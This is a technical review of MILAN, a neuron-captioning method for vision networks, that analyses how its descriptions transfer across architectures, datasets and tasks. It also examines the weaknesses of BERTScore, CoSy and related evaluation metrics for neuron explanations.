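MILAN's average BERTScore against annotators' descriptions is about .42 when it describes new neurons from a network that supplied its training data. The average is about .32 when the network's architecture, dataset or training task is new to it. Both averages are calculated from thirteen experiments in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Network Dissection, which isn't trained on the annotators' descriptions, scores between .21 and .25 on the four networks where the paper compares the two methods. So MILAN transfers to unfamiliar networks, but loses much of its advantage over Network Dissection.

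### The thirteen experiments

In each experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a new captioner on part of MILANNOTATIONS and compared its descriptions of other neurons in the dataset with human descriptions. They present these tests mainly as a sanity check on the learned models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

Six of the experiments stay within a single network. The captioner trains on 90% of the network's neurons and describes the other 10%:

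| Network | Training images | Training neurons | Test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,037 | 115 | .39 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,239 | 137 | .47 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 3,514 | 390 | .35 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 3,514 | 390 | .28 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,370 | 374 | .49 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,493 | 499 | .52 |

The training counts are calculated by subtraction and include the neurons used only to decide when to stop training. These training sets are small for a captioner. Hernandez and colleagues found training unstable at this size, so they stopped only after ten passes without improvement, instead of the usual four.

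The other seven experiments leave out whole networks:

| Trained on | Tested on | Training neurons | Test neurons | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 2,528 | 7,808 | .28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 7,808 | 2,528 | .35 |
| All convolutional networks | DINO | 19,072 | 1,200 | .34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 8,800 or 10,000 | 10,272 | .30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 10,272 | 8,800 | .33 |
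| Classifiers | BigGAN | 10,336 | 8,736 | .34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 8,736 | 10,336 | .27 |

The 8,800 ImageNet test neurons don't include DINO's 1,200, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the ImageNet training set includes them.

Most of these experiments change only one thing. AlexNet and ResNet152, for example, differ only in architecture. The DINO experiment is harder because both the architecture and the training task are new to the captioner, so its score of .34 is probably the best evidence in the paper that MILAN transfers.

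The evidence would be better if DINO had a within-network score for comparison. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that MILAN labels the transformer's neurons correctly as often as AlexNet's, because DINO's score of .34 is close to AlexNet's .35. But a captioner trained on DINO's own neurons might score .36 or .50, and the loss from transfer would be much larger in the second case. A 10% sample of DINO would have had 120 neurons, slightly more than the 115 used for one of the AlexNets.

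None of the experiments tests an unfamiliar kind of image, such as medical scans, because all seven networks learned from ImageNet or Places365.

### Which direction is harder?

Hernandez and colleagues note that transfer between tasks is asymmetric. A captioner trained on classifiers scores .34 on BigGAN, while one trained on BigGAN scores .27 on classifiers, which they call the hardest direction of all. Transfer between the two architectures is similarly asymmetric, with scores of .35 for AlexNet and .28 for ResNet152.

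However, these scores also depend on how predictable the test network's descriptions are. The annotators agreed less with each other about ResNet152 than about AlexNet, so a captioner should score lower on ResNet152 even if it loses nothing in the transfer. The within-network scores allow a rough correction. The table below averages them over the test networks, weighted by the number of neurons in each, and subtracts the transfer score:

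| Trained on | Tested on | Within-network average | Transfer score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | .32 | .28 | .04 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | .43 | .35 | .08 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | .42 | .30 | .12 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | .41 | .33 | .08 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | .51 | .34 | .17 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | .34 | .27 | .07 |

Both asymmetries are now reversed. The largest drop occurs when a captioner trained on classifiers is tested on BigGAN, although the raw scores make this look like the easier direction. Within-network scores on BigGAN are so high that a captioner can score a third lower there and still do better than one tested on classifiers.

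Training set size does not explain why the captioner trained on ResNet152 lost more than the one trained on AlexNet. The ResNet152 captioner lost .08 even though it was trained on 7,808 neurons, at least six times as many as either within-network AlexNet captioner. The AlexNet captioner lost only .04 after training on 2,528 neurons, fewer than either within-network ResNet152 captioner.

Some of BigGAN's drop may come from wording. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024), a later attempt to improve MILAN's decoder, lists the ten most frequent words in the descriptions of each Places365 network. BigGAN's list includes "items", "merchandise" and "store", none of which are on the lists for AlexNet or ResNet152. A captioner trained on BigGAN can learn that "merchandise" is a likely word, while one trained on classifiers might recognise the same objects, call them "products" and get a lower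 score. The captioner trained on classifiers may also recognise less in BigGAN's generated images because they look different from photographs, and the scores can't separate these two explanations.

The transfer scores look weaker when compared with those of Network Dissection, which uses a fixed list of one-word labels. Network Dissection averages .23 over the same classifiers, only .04 below the captioner trained on BigGAN. The captioner trained on AlexNet leads by about the same amount on ResNet152. The captioner trained on ResNet152 has a much larger lead on the AlexNets, scoring .35 against Network Dissection's .22.

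### Leaving out one network at a time

For their main comparison with older methods, Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on six of the seven networks and tested it on the seventh. They report results for the four classifiers. The "captioner alone" column is the captioner's most probable phrase, with no correction for the description prior, and the last column repeats the within-network scores:

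| Left-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | MILAN, within network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 | .39 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .47 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .28 |

MILAN scores highest of the four methods on every network, but the comparison somewhat disadvantages the baselines. Hernandez and colleagues ran Network Dissection without its texture labels, which probably lowered its scores on early layers. They ran Compositional Explanations with formulas of up to three concepts and no length penalty, and they attribute its low scores to a smaller vocabulary and to these complex formulas, which reduce precision. A string of concepts joined by AND and OR doesn't look much like an annotator's phrase,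 so a score near zero is weak evidence that the formulas describe the neurons badly.

The comparison with the captioner alone is cleaner because only reranking differs. Reranking adds .04, .06, .08 and .01, or about .05 on average. The description prior comes from descriptions of the other six networks, so the generic phrases it penalizes must be common across networks.

In the last two columns, MILAN averages .35 on a left-out network and .37 within a network, but the within-network captioners had far less training data. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the within-network captioner was trained on 1,037 neurons and the leave-one-out captioner on 19,120, 18 times as many. The larger set roughly makes up for having no neurons from the network itself. People who want to use MILAN on a new network can train it on all of MILANNOTATIONS, but the similar scores don't mean that neurons in a new network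 are as easy to describe as those in a familiar one.

A left-out network is also only partly new to the captioner. When AlexNet trained on ImageNet is left out, the other AlexNet stays in the training data, and so do three other networks trained on ImageNet. The captioner has therefore been trained on examples of the architecture, the images and the task, though not in that combination.

The earlier experiments give an idea of how much the remaining sibling helps. MILAN averages .37 on the AlexNets when one of them stays in the training set, and .35 when it trains only on ResNet152. On ResNet152, its average falls from .33 to .28 when it trains only on AlexNet. These drops of .02 and .05 come from removing the sibling together with BigGAN, DINO and well over half of the training neurons, so the sibling alone probably adds less, unless the descriptions of BigGAN and DINO were lowering the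 captioner's scores.

Differences this small may be partly noise, and the paper gives no error bars. Fauzulhaq and colleagues unintentionally provided a check when they retrained MILAN's design with a different batch size and learning rate. They also made their own split of the neurons in the three Places365 networks, because they couldn't find out which neurons Hernandez and colleagues had tested on. The within-network score went from .47 to .40 on AlexNet, from .28 to .31 on ResNet152, and from .52 to .53 on BigGAN. The widest gap in the table above, .47 against .37, shrinks to .03 with their AlexNet figure. With their ResNet152 figure, MILAN no longer does better on ResNet152 when it hasn't trained on any of that network's neurons.

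### Do stronger decoders transfer better?

MILAN's decoder learns all its English from about 60,000 short phrases written by annotators. A decoder pretrained on other English text might describe unfamiliar neurons better, because it wouldn't have to learn from those phrases that, for example, spectators make up a crowd.

*DeViL* tests this idea on the same thirteen splits. Its model uses a frozen pretrained language model, OPT-125M, and trains only a translation network, a transformer that converts image features into ten vectors that prompt the language model. To describe a neuron, DeViL pools the features of the 15 masked images. The paper also tests ClipCap, an earlier captioning model that likewise trains a translation network in front of a pretrained language model. ClipCap takes its features from CLIP, an image encoder trained on image-text pairs from the web. The paper tests two versions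 of DeViL, one with CLIP and one with ResNet101, the encoder that MILAN uses.

| Trained on | Tested on | MILAN | ClipCap | DeViL, ResNet101 | DeViL, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | .28 | .33 | .30 | .30 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | .35 | .35 | .36 | .36 |
| Convolutional | DINO | .34 | .38 | .37 | .37 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | .30 | .32 | .33 | .33 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | .33 | .31 | .33 | .32 |
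| Classifiers | BigGAN | .34 | .37 | .36 | .35 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | .27 | .27 | .28 | .29 |
| **Average of the seven transfer splits** | | **.316** | **.333** | **.333** | **.331** |
| **Average of the six within-network splits** | | **.417** | **.437** | **.443** | **.442** |
| **Average of all thirteen** | | **.362** | **.381** | **.384** | **.382** |

The newer captioners score slightly higher than MILAN, but their scores still drop about as much on new networks. They gain between .02 and .03 within a network and a little under .02 on the transfer splits. The gap between the two kinds of split is .10 for MILAN and ClipCap and .11 for both versions of DeViL. This suggests that limited English isn't MILAN's main problem with new networks, since a pretrained language model should then have narrowed the gap. The transfer gains are more trustworthy than the within-network gains because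 whole networks define the transfer test sets, whereas the within-network samples may not contain the same neurons as MILAN's.

Changing the encoder made even less difference. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images than ResNet101, yet the two versions of DeViL transfer almost equally well. That isn't too surprising, since none of the splits includes the unfamiliar kinds of image where CLIP might help more.

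As with MILAN, the performance of ClipCap and both versions of DeViL drops more when transferring from ResNet152 to AlexNet, and from classifiers to BigGAN, than in the reverse directions. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of MILAN's decoder.

DeViL and ClipCap differ by .001 in average BERTScore, but DeViL leads by more on other metrics. It scores 6.28 against 3.99 on BLEU and 33.7 against 25.1 on CIDEr, which gives more weight to rarer words and phrases. It also leads on METEOR (11.3 to 9.62), ROUGE-L (30.6 to 27.0) and SPICE (13.3 to 10.8). DeViL's descriptions therefore share more of the annotators' wording. The paper reports these metrics only as averages over the splits and gives no figures for MILAN, so we can't tell from them whether the extra overlap holds on new networks.

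MAMI changes less, keeping the LSTM and adding two attention mechanisms to MILAN's original one, then summing the results of all three. Fauzulhaq and colleagues wanted to handle long descriptions better, as the longest for ResNet152 has 47 words. With the three Places365 networks pooled, MAMI had a BERTScore of .481, against .473 for their retrained MILAN, and a BLEU score of 17.7, against 14.6. But on each network separately, a decoder with only one of the new mechanisms had a higher BERTScore than MAMI's combination of three.

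MAMI's score of .481 isn't comparable with DeViL's .382. Nearly half of the neurons used by Fauzulhaq and colleagues come from BigGAN, whose descriptions are the easiest to predict. They also report no test on a network left out of training, so their results show only that different attention can help on networks used in training.

Three alternatives to MILAN's decoder gave only these small gains, so the training data probably limits transfer more than the decoder does. Reranking added about .05 on left-out networks, more than ClipCap or DeViL gained on the transfer splits, without adding any knowledge of English or of images.

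### Why new networks have familiar neurons

MILAN should transfer well to a new network if that network's exemplar sets resemble those it was trained on. But two networks could in principle solve the same task with neurons that have nothing in common, so the evidence has to come from comparing networks directly.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched for matching neurons in eight vision models. Five of them analyse images, and they include an ordinary ResNet50 classifier, a DINO transformer and CLIP. The other three generate images, and one of these is BigGAN. The method takes images from a generator, runs them through an image-analysing model, and records each neuron's activation map in both. For neurons $u$ and $v$ in different models, with activations $a_u$ and $a_v$ at each position $t$ of each image $i$, it computes the correlation

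$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} \frac{a_u(i,t) - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{a_v(i,t) - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a neuron's mean activation and standard deviation, and $N$ is the total number of positions. Two neurons correlate highly if they are active in the same parts of the same images. The method keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches. A neuron that matches across all the models in a comparison is a "Rosetta Neuron".

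About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for a given set of models and images. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, they include the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. MILAN's annotators described the same kinds of things. The shared neurons appear in models with different architectures and training tasks, two of the changes that MILAN's experiments test.

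Correlation can also match neurons for the wrong reason. In one image, a dog's tongue isn't visible, but matched neurons in two models are active where it would be. They may have learned where tongues usually are, in which case a description such as "tongues" would be slightly wrong for both.

Shared concepts don't have to sit in single neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, look for concepts that may be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large learned dictionary. Theirs covers three models at once: DINOv2, which is a successor to DINO, an ImageNet classifier, and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Each model $i$ has its own encoder, but they all write into the same list of concepts $Z$, and each model $j$ has its own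 dictionary $D^{(j)}$ for turning that list back into activations:

$$Z = \text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big) \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \hat{A}^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

Here $A^{(i)}$ holds the activations of model $i$, $W^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are learned, and TopK keeps only the few strongest concepts for each input. At each training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and reconstructs all three models' activations from the result. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the three errors, so a concept is most useful if it helps predict the other models' activations.

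The shared concepts range from colours and basic shapes to parts, objects and groups of objects. Thasarathan and colleagues also report a strong correlation between how universal and how important a concept is, which is encouraging for transfer. But the training rewards shared concepts, so their number is partly a result of the method. The researchers also found features specific to DINOv2, even though all three models are transformers and the training images were ImageNet photographs.

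These findings explain why MILAN's task on a new network is feasible, but they don't establish that MILAN transfers because networks share neurons. A captioner that could describe any set of image regions would transfer even to a network that shared no neurons with those it was trained on. Scoring MILAN separately on a new network's Rosetta Neurons and on its other neurons could test this. A much lower score on the others would mean that MILAN mostly recognises kinds of neuron that were in its training data.

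The answer matters more for large networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted Rosetta Neurons in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They matched image-analysing transformers with image generators of similar size, and this time a match had to be each neuron's single closest. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number $x$:

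$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

Larger models have more shared neurons, but because $\alpha$ is below 1, these make up a smaller fraction of all neurons. The models in the study range from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Over that range, the formula implies that the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of about 4 to 7, while their fraction falls to 26–44% of its starting value. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

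The shared neurons also became easier to interpret as the models grew, while the others became harder to interpret. Dravid and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and counting how often it judged that a single visual feature explained them. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge, but in a separate check it correctly predicted whether new images would activate a neuron 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

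MILAN's experiments stop at networks published by 2021, so what follows is a guess. Its average score would probably fall in larger models, because more of their neurons would have no counterpart in MILANNOTATIONS and more would respond to several unrelated things. Its descriptions of neurons that do have counterparts might be just as accurate or even better.

The number of shared neurons followed the power law with model size in DINOv2, but didn't rise steadily with size in its successor, DINOv3. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because DINOv3's training adds constraints on its intermediate layers. If they are right, changing how a network is trained can change how many shared neurons it has, even when the architecture is much the same.

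## Does agreement with annotators show that a description is right?

MILAN agrees with annotators more than annotators agree with each other. Its BERTScores run from .27 to .52, while inter-annotator agreement runs from .17 to .27. At face value, this would make MILAN better than people at describing neurons, which Hernandez and colleagues don't claim. Here are the figures side by side, with MILAN's within-network scores:

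| Network | Annotators with each other | MILAN | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .25 | .39 | .24 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .27 | .47 | .21 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .21 | .35 | .25 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .17 | .28 | .22 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | .26 | .49 | not reported |
| BigGAN, Places365 | .24 | .52 | not reported |

Even Network Dissection outscores the annotators on both ResNets. Something about the comparison must favour automatic descriptions.

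### How a captioner can outscore people

One possible cause is that MILAN's phrase gets the best of its scores against a neuron's three human descriptions, which is a common convention. The phrase would then only have to resemble one of them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* doesn't specify whether it uses the best score or the average, and the choice could matter a lot. Suppose a phrase's score against a single description averages .22, with a standard deviation of .2 (both figures are illustrative). The best of three independent scores would then average about .39. Real scores for the same neuron are unlikely to be independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap.

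Another possible cause would be to MILAN's credit. Each worker's description mixes what the exemplars have in common with that worker's own choices of wording and detail. A captioner trained on thousands of descriptions can learn the common part and leave out the individual choices. To see the effect, treat a description as a point $d = c + e$, where $c$ is the common content for that neuron and $e$ is one worker's deviation from it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $e$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of $c$ from one neuron to another. The average squared distances from an annotator's description are then:

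| Distance from an annotator's description to | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| another annotator's description of the same neuron | $2\sigma^2$ |
| a perfect captioner's description, $c$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| one fixed phrase at the centre of all descriptions | $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ |

The same reasoning should roughly apply to BERTScore, although it isn't a squared distance. A perfect captioner scores better than the annotators, as MILAN does. But so does a fixed phrase that ignores the neuron, if annotators differ more over one neuron ($\sigma^2$) than neurons differ from each other ($\tau^2$).

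MILAN's descriptions tend to be short and general. On held-out neurons they average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators' descriptions. The captioner trained on classifiers used only 202 different words to describe 8,736 BigGAN neurons. A short phrase has fewer unmatched words for BERTScore to penalise, and a vague word like "objects" has a fairly close match in many human descriptions.

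Network Dissection helps to separate these causes because it was never trained on annotators' sentences, so it can't have averaged out their individual choices. Its lead over the annotators on the ResNets probably comes from the scoring, which may favor its short labels or help them by counting only the best of three matches.

However, BERTScore rewards more than vagueness. Reranking raised MILAN's scores on left-out networks, but it should have lowered them if the most generic phrase always scored highest.

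### One word for every neuron

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports a control that gives every neuron the same description, "depictions". The researchers took 103 random neurons from the four residual stages of the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. They used only neurons they considered reliable, meaning that at least two of the three human descriptions had a similarity above .81 according to CLIP's text encoder.

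They compared the fixed word with three methods. One was MILAN trained on Places365, which makes this a test of transfer between datasets as well. The second was CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a neuron's activations to words from a long list. The third was their own Describe-and-Dissect, which has a general-purpose model caption the neuron's top images and a language model summarise the captions. They measured similarity to the human descriptions with CLIP, with a sentence-embedding model called mpnet, and with BERTScore, apparently in its raw form:

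| Description | CLIP | mpnet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | **.786** | **.250** | **.854** |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .777 | .109 | .849 |
| MILAN | .770 | .139 | .847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .739 | .197 | .837 |
| Annotators with each other | .788 | .122 | .848 |

"Depictions" beats all three methods on every average. It is also closer to the annotators than they are to each other on two of the three metrics. A description with no information about the neuron can therefore produce the same puzzle as MILAN's scores.

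The averages hide only two exceptions, both in the last stage, where Describe-and-Dissect edges ahead on CLIP and BERTScore. MILAN loses to "depictions" in every stage on every metric:

| Stage | CLIP: MILAN | CLIP: "depictions" | mpnet: MILAN | mpnet: "depictions" | BERTScore: MILAN | BERTScore: "depictions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .744 | .775 | .080 | .249 | .843 | .851 |
| 2 | .763 | .799 | .114 | .251 | .847 | .860 |
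| 3 | .789 | .790 | .146 | .248 | .852 | .858 |
| 4 | .774 | .782 | .197 | .250 | .846 | .848 |

MILAN is generally closer to the fixed word in the later stages. That would make sense if late neurons differ more in ways people can name, since a single phrase would then fit each of them less well.

The metrics also rank the real methods differently. CLIP and BERTScore put Describe-and-Dissect first and CLIP-Dissect last, while mpnet gives the exact reverse order. The researchers conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is unreliable as a ground truth for comparing methods because of noise and disagreement among the annotators.

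The metrics are probably part of the problem, since they ranked the same methods in opposite orders against the same human descriptions. The sample is also small, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the word "depictions". If they tried many words and kept the best, that word's lead is somewhat inflated.

The scores don't match those of Hernandez and colleagues either. With the baseline of about .83, the annotators' .848 converts to a rescaled score of about .11. Hernandez and colleagues report .21 for the same network, even though they didn't select neurons on which people agreed. The two papers therefore probably compute BERTScore differently. In the later paper, MILAN scores .847 and the annotators .848, so MILAN no longer has a lead. This would be expected if much of its original lead came from taking the best of three matches, but the selection of neurons and the change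 of training data could also have reduced the lead.

None of this shows that MILAN's descriptions are bad. If a measure doesn't distinguish a good description from "depictions", neither a low score nor a high one is informative. Hernandez and colleagues called their scores a sanity check and argued that the final test of such a tool is whether people can act on its output.

Better annotators wouldn't fully solve the problem. Kopf and colleagues point out that comparing a description with what people wrote about the top images tests whether the description fits those images, which may not represent how the neuron behaves in general.

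### Tests on the neuron itself

CoSy, Kopf and colleagues' framework, tests a description without annotators by generating images from it and measuring whether they activate the neuron. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL generates 50 images for each description. The prompt puts "realistic photo of a close up of" before the description for networks trained on ImageNet, and "photo of" for Places365. CoSy runs these images through the target network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs from the network's validation data. It then averages each activation map to get one number per image.

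Let $A_1$ be the activations on the $m$ generated images and $A_0$ those on the $n$ control images. CoSy computes two scores:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b] \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{s_0}$$

AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image. A value of 1 is perfect and .5 is chance. MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation $s_0$ of the control activations. For example, if the control activations are .1, .2, .3 and .8 and the generated images give .5 and .9, the generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so AUC is .875 and MAD is about 1.1.

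Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the class names. Across four networks, correct names had an average AUC of .98 or .99, and randomly chosen names had .44 to .49. The average MAD was at least 6.46 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. Unlike the text comparisons, CoSy can clearly separate a correct description from a random one, at least for neurons that detect nameable objects.

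They then compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which chooses the dataset label that best separates images by the neuron's activation. The table gives the average AUC for 50 random neurons near the end of each network:

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | .61 | .93 | .93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | .44 | .95 | .96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | .53 | .78 | .89 |
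| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | .59 | .95 | .73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | .56 | .82 | .85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | .65 | .92 | .94 |

MILAN averages .56 over the six networks, against .89 for CLIP-Dissect and .88 for INVERT. Its MAD ranges from −0.08 to 1.11, while the other two methods never average below 1.29. Kopf and colleagues describe MILAN's performance as close to random guessing, which is a little harsh for some networks. Judging by the spread of the scores, its averages on ResNet18, DINO and the Places365 ResNet50 are about three or more standard errors above .5, but its averages on the other three networks are hard to distinguish from chance.

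The test disadvantages MILAN in several ways. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators struggle with such abstract prompts, but argue that explanations should be understandable to people anyway. However, "white areas" is easy for people to understand, even though a generator asked for a realistic close-up of white areas could produce almost anything.

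Averaging the activation map also suits MILAN poorly, because MILAN describes the small regions where a neuron fires most strongly, and a neuron can respond intensely to one corner of an image without raising the average much. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, one of the two scores in the test. CLIP-Dissect's word list included the names of the dataset's classes, which should help it label neurons so close to the output.

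These objections probably explain part of the gap but not all of it, because CLIP-Dissect doesn't optimise AUC and still leads MILAN by at least .25 on every network.

### Too broad or too narrow

CoSy's scores have a blind spot of their own. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 metrics into one framework, where each metric compares two lists: how strongly the neuron responds to each input, and whether the described concept is present in it. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds only to pets and six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

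| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | .67 | 1 | .67 |
| cat | .33 | 1 | .33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | .5 | .5 |

Recall here is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. (BERTScore's recall and precision are different because they compare words.) "Animal" and "pet" get the same recall, while "dog" and "pet" get the same precision. Only IoU gives the correct description, "pet", a higher score than all the others.

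Their two sanity checks apply this idea to real neurons. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct concept and deletes half of its labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random labels until the concept is twice as common, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language settings:

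| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Oikarinen and colleagues require a score to fall for more than 90% of both real and simulated neurons. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) pass. They regard passing as necessary for a reliable metric, but not sufficient. The results were essentially the same in a less artificial test that replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

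CoSy's two metrics therefore catch descriptions that are too broad but often miss ones that are too narrow. If the description is "dog" and the neuron responds to all pets, the generated images of dogs will activate it strongly. Cats in the control set will too, which ought to count against "dog", but there are usually too few of them to affect the score. Kopf and colleagues illustrated how little such images matter by removing the correct class from the control set. The average AUC for correct names stayed at .98 to .99.

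A different formula wouldn't easily fix this. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, evaluations that rely on generated images can only use metrics that fail the Missing Labels Test, because the prompts supply incomplete labels, with no record of which control images also contain the concept.

Asking people whether a description fits the top images has the opposite bias, because it effectively measures recall. BERTScore isn't one of the 18 metrics, but using it to compare a description with MILANNOTATIONS has the same bias, because the annotators also saw only the top images.

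This is one way to reconcile MILAN's results. A description such as "similar patterns" may be true of all 15 exemplars and close to what annotators wrote, yet also be true of countless images that leave the neuron inactive. It would then score well on agreement with annotators and badly in CoSy. CoSy's bias doesn't account for MILAN's low scores if MILAN's main fault is vagueness, which CoSy detects well. But the bias may inflate the scores of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, whose specific labels could be too narrow without losing points, so the real gap between the methods could be smaller than .3.

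### Which transfer claims hold up?

The claim that MILAN correctly describes neurons in new networks is the least well supported. The BERTScores can't establish it without a constant-description baseline, which Hernandez and colleagues don't report. Transfer from Places365 to ImageNet looks particularly doubtful. MILAN scored .33 in that direction in the original experiments, but in the later test on ResNet152 neurons, a Places365-trained MILAN did worse than the constant description "depictions".

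Agreement with annotators drops from about .42 within a network to .32 on new ones. A fixed phrase would score the same whichever networks supplied the training data, so the within-network captioner must have learned something that doesn't carry over. The scores don't show whether it learned about the neurons or about the words annotators used for them.

CoSy supports a weaker form of the claim by Hernandez and colleagues that MILAN does as well on a transformer as on AlexNet. MILAN's average AUC is .56 on the two transformers and .57 on the four convolutional networks, which gives no sign that transformers are harder. But these scores are so close to chance that they mostly show MILAN doing poorly on both. Kopf and colleagues didn't test AlexNet, ResNet152 or BigGAN, so their results can't show how much accuracy MILAN loses outside its seed networks. The DINO model they tested is at least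 closely related to a seed network, yet MILAN's score of .59 on it is no better than its score on ResNet18, so unfamiliar networks may not be the main reason for its low scores.

The annotators' descriptions remain the only evidence about transfer between classifiers and image generators, because CoSy has to feed images into the target network and BigGAN doesn't take images as input.

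## What happens when a neuron detects something the annotators never described?

MILAN outputs a phrase for every neuron, even one that detects something its annotators never described. In the published examples, this phrase is either the name of something familiar or a vague remark about colours. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives four failures:

| A person's description | MILAN's description | Fault, according to the paper |
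|---|---|---|
| "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" | "noodle dishes" | incorrect generalization |
| "sea life" | "similar color patterns" | vague phrase for a concept not in the training set |
| "the crowd" | "athletes" | context mistaken for the highlighted region |
| "dog faces and cupcakes" | leaves out the cupcakes | semantic error |

Hernandez and colleagues present the first three as possible with new visual concepts. They don't say which networks supplied the training data in each case, so readers can't check whether it lacked sea life. The last two failures could also happen with concepts that annotators had described many times.

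### Where the failures arise

The paper names these faults without testing what causes them. We can infer some likely causes from the algorithm, most easily in the case of the crowd. The last stage of MILAN's encoder, ResNet101, represents a standard-size photograph as a 7 × 7 grid. The values in each cell depend on most of the photograph, and this stage supplies 2,048 of the 3,904 numbers that represent an image. When MILAN uses the mask to select the cells that cover the spectators, those cells also contain information about the players, which lets the decoder name the athletes and omit the crowd.

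The training descriptions may contribute to this fault. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) discuss a neuron in ResNet152's first layer that probably detects blue. Their method labelled it "underwater", and they note that the human annotators made the same mistake. A filter in that layer covers only 7 × 7 pixels, far too few to show an underwater scene. A captioner trained on such descriptions can learn to name the scene around a feature instead of the feature itself.

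The encoder probably didn't cause the error with the noodle dishes, because ImageNet's classes include trombones, French horns and carbonara, and ResNet101 learned to tell them apart, at least in whole photographs. The decoder, however, had to learn from the annotators' phrases which words go with which features. If few of those phrases mentioned brass instruments, the decoder would use words for other yellow, curved things.

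Reranking may have made this worse. It can only choose among the captioner's 50 candidates, and because it favours rare phrases whether they are right or wrong, it can rank a specific wrong description above a safe one. For example, if annotators write "yellow objects" 1,000 times as often as "noodle dishes", the correction with MILAN's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$ favours "noodle dishes" by a factor of $1000^{0.2}$, or about four.

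The noodle example is also less clear than the paper suggests. The annotator's list includes food, so some of the exemplars may show noodles. In that case, MILAN described one part of a mixed neuron and left out the rest. In a clearer example, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to label a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and it described all brass instruments as flutes. This description is much closer to correct, perhaps because annotators had described flutes.

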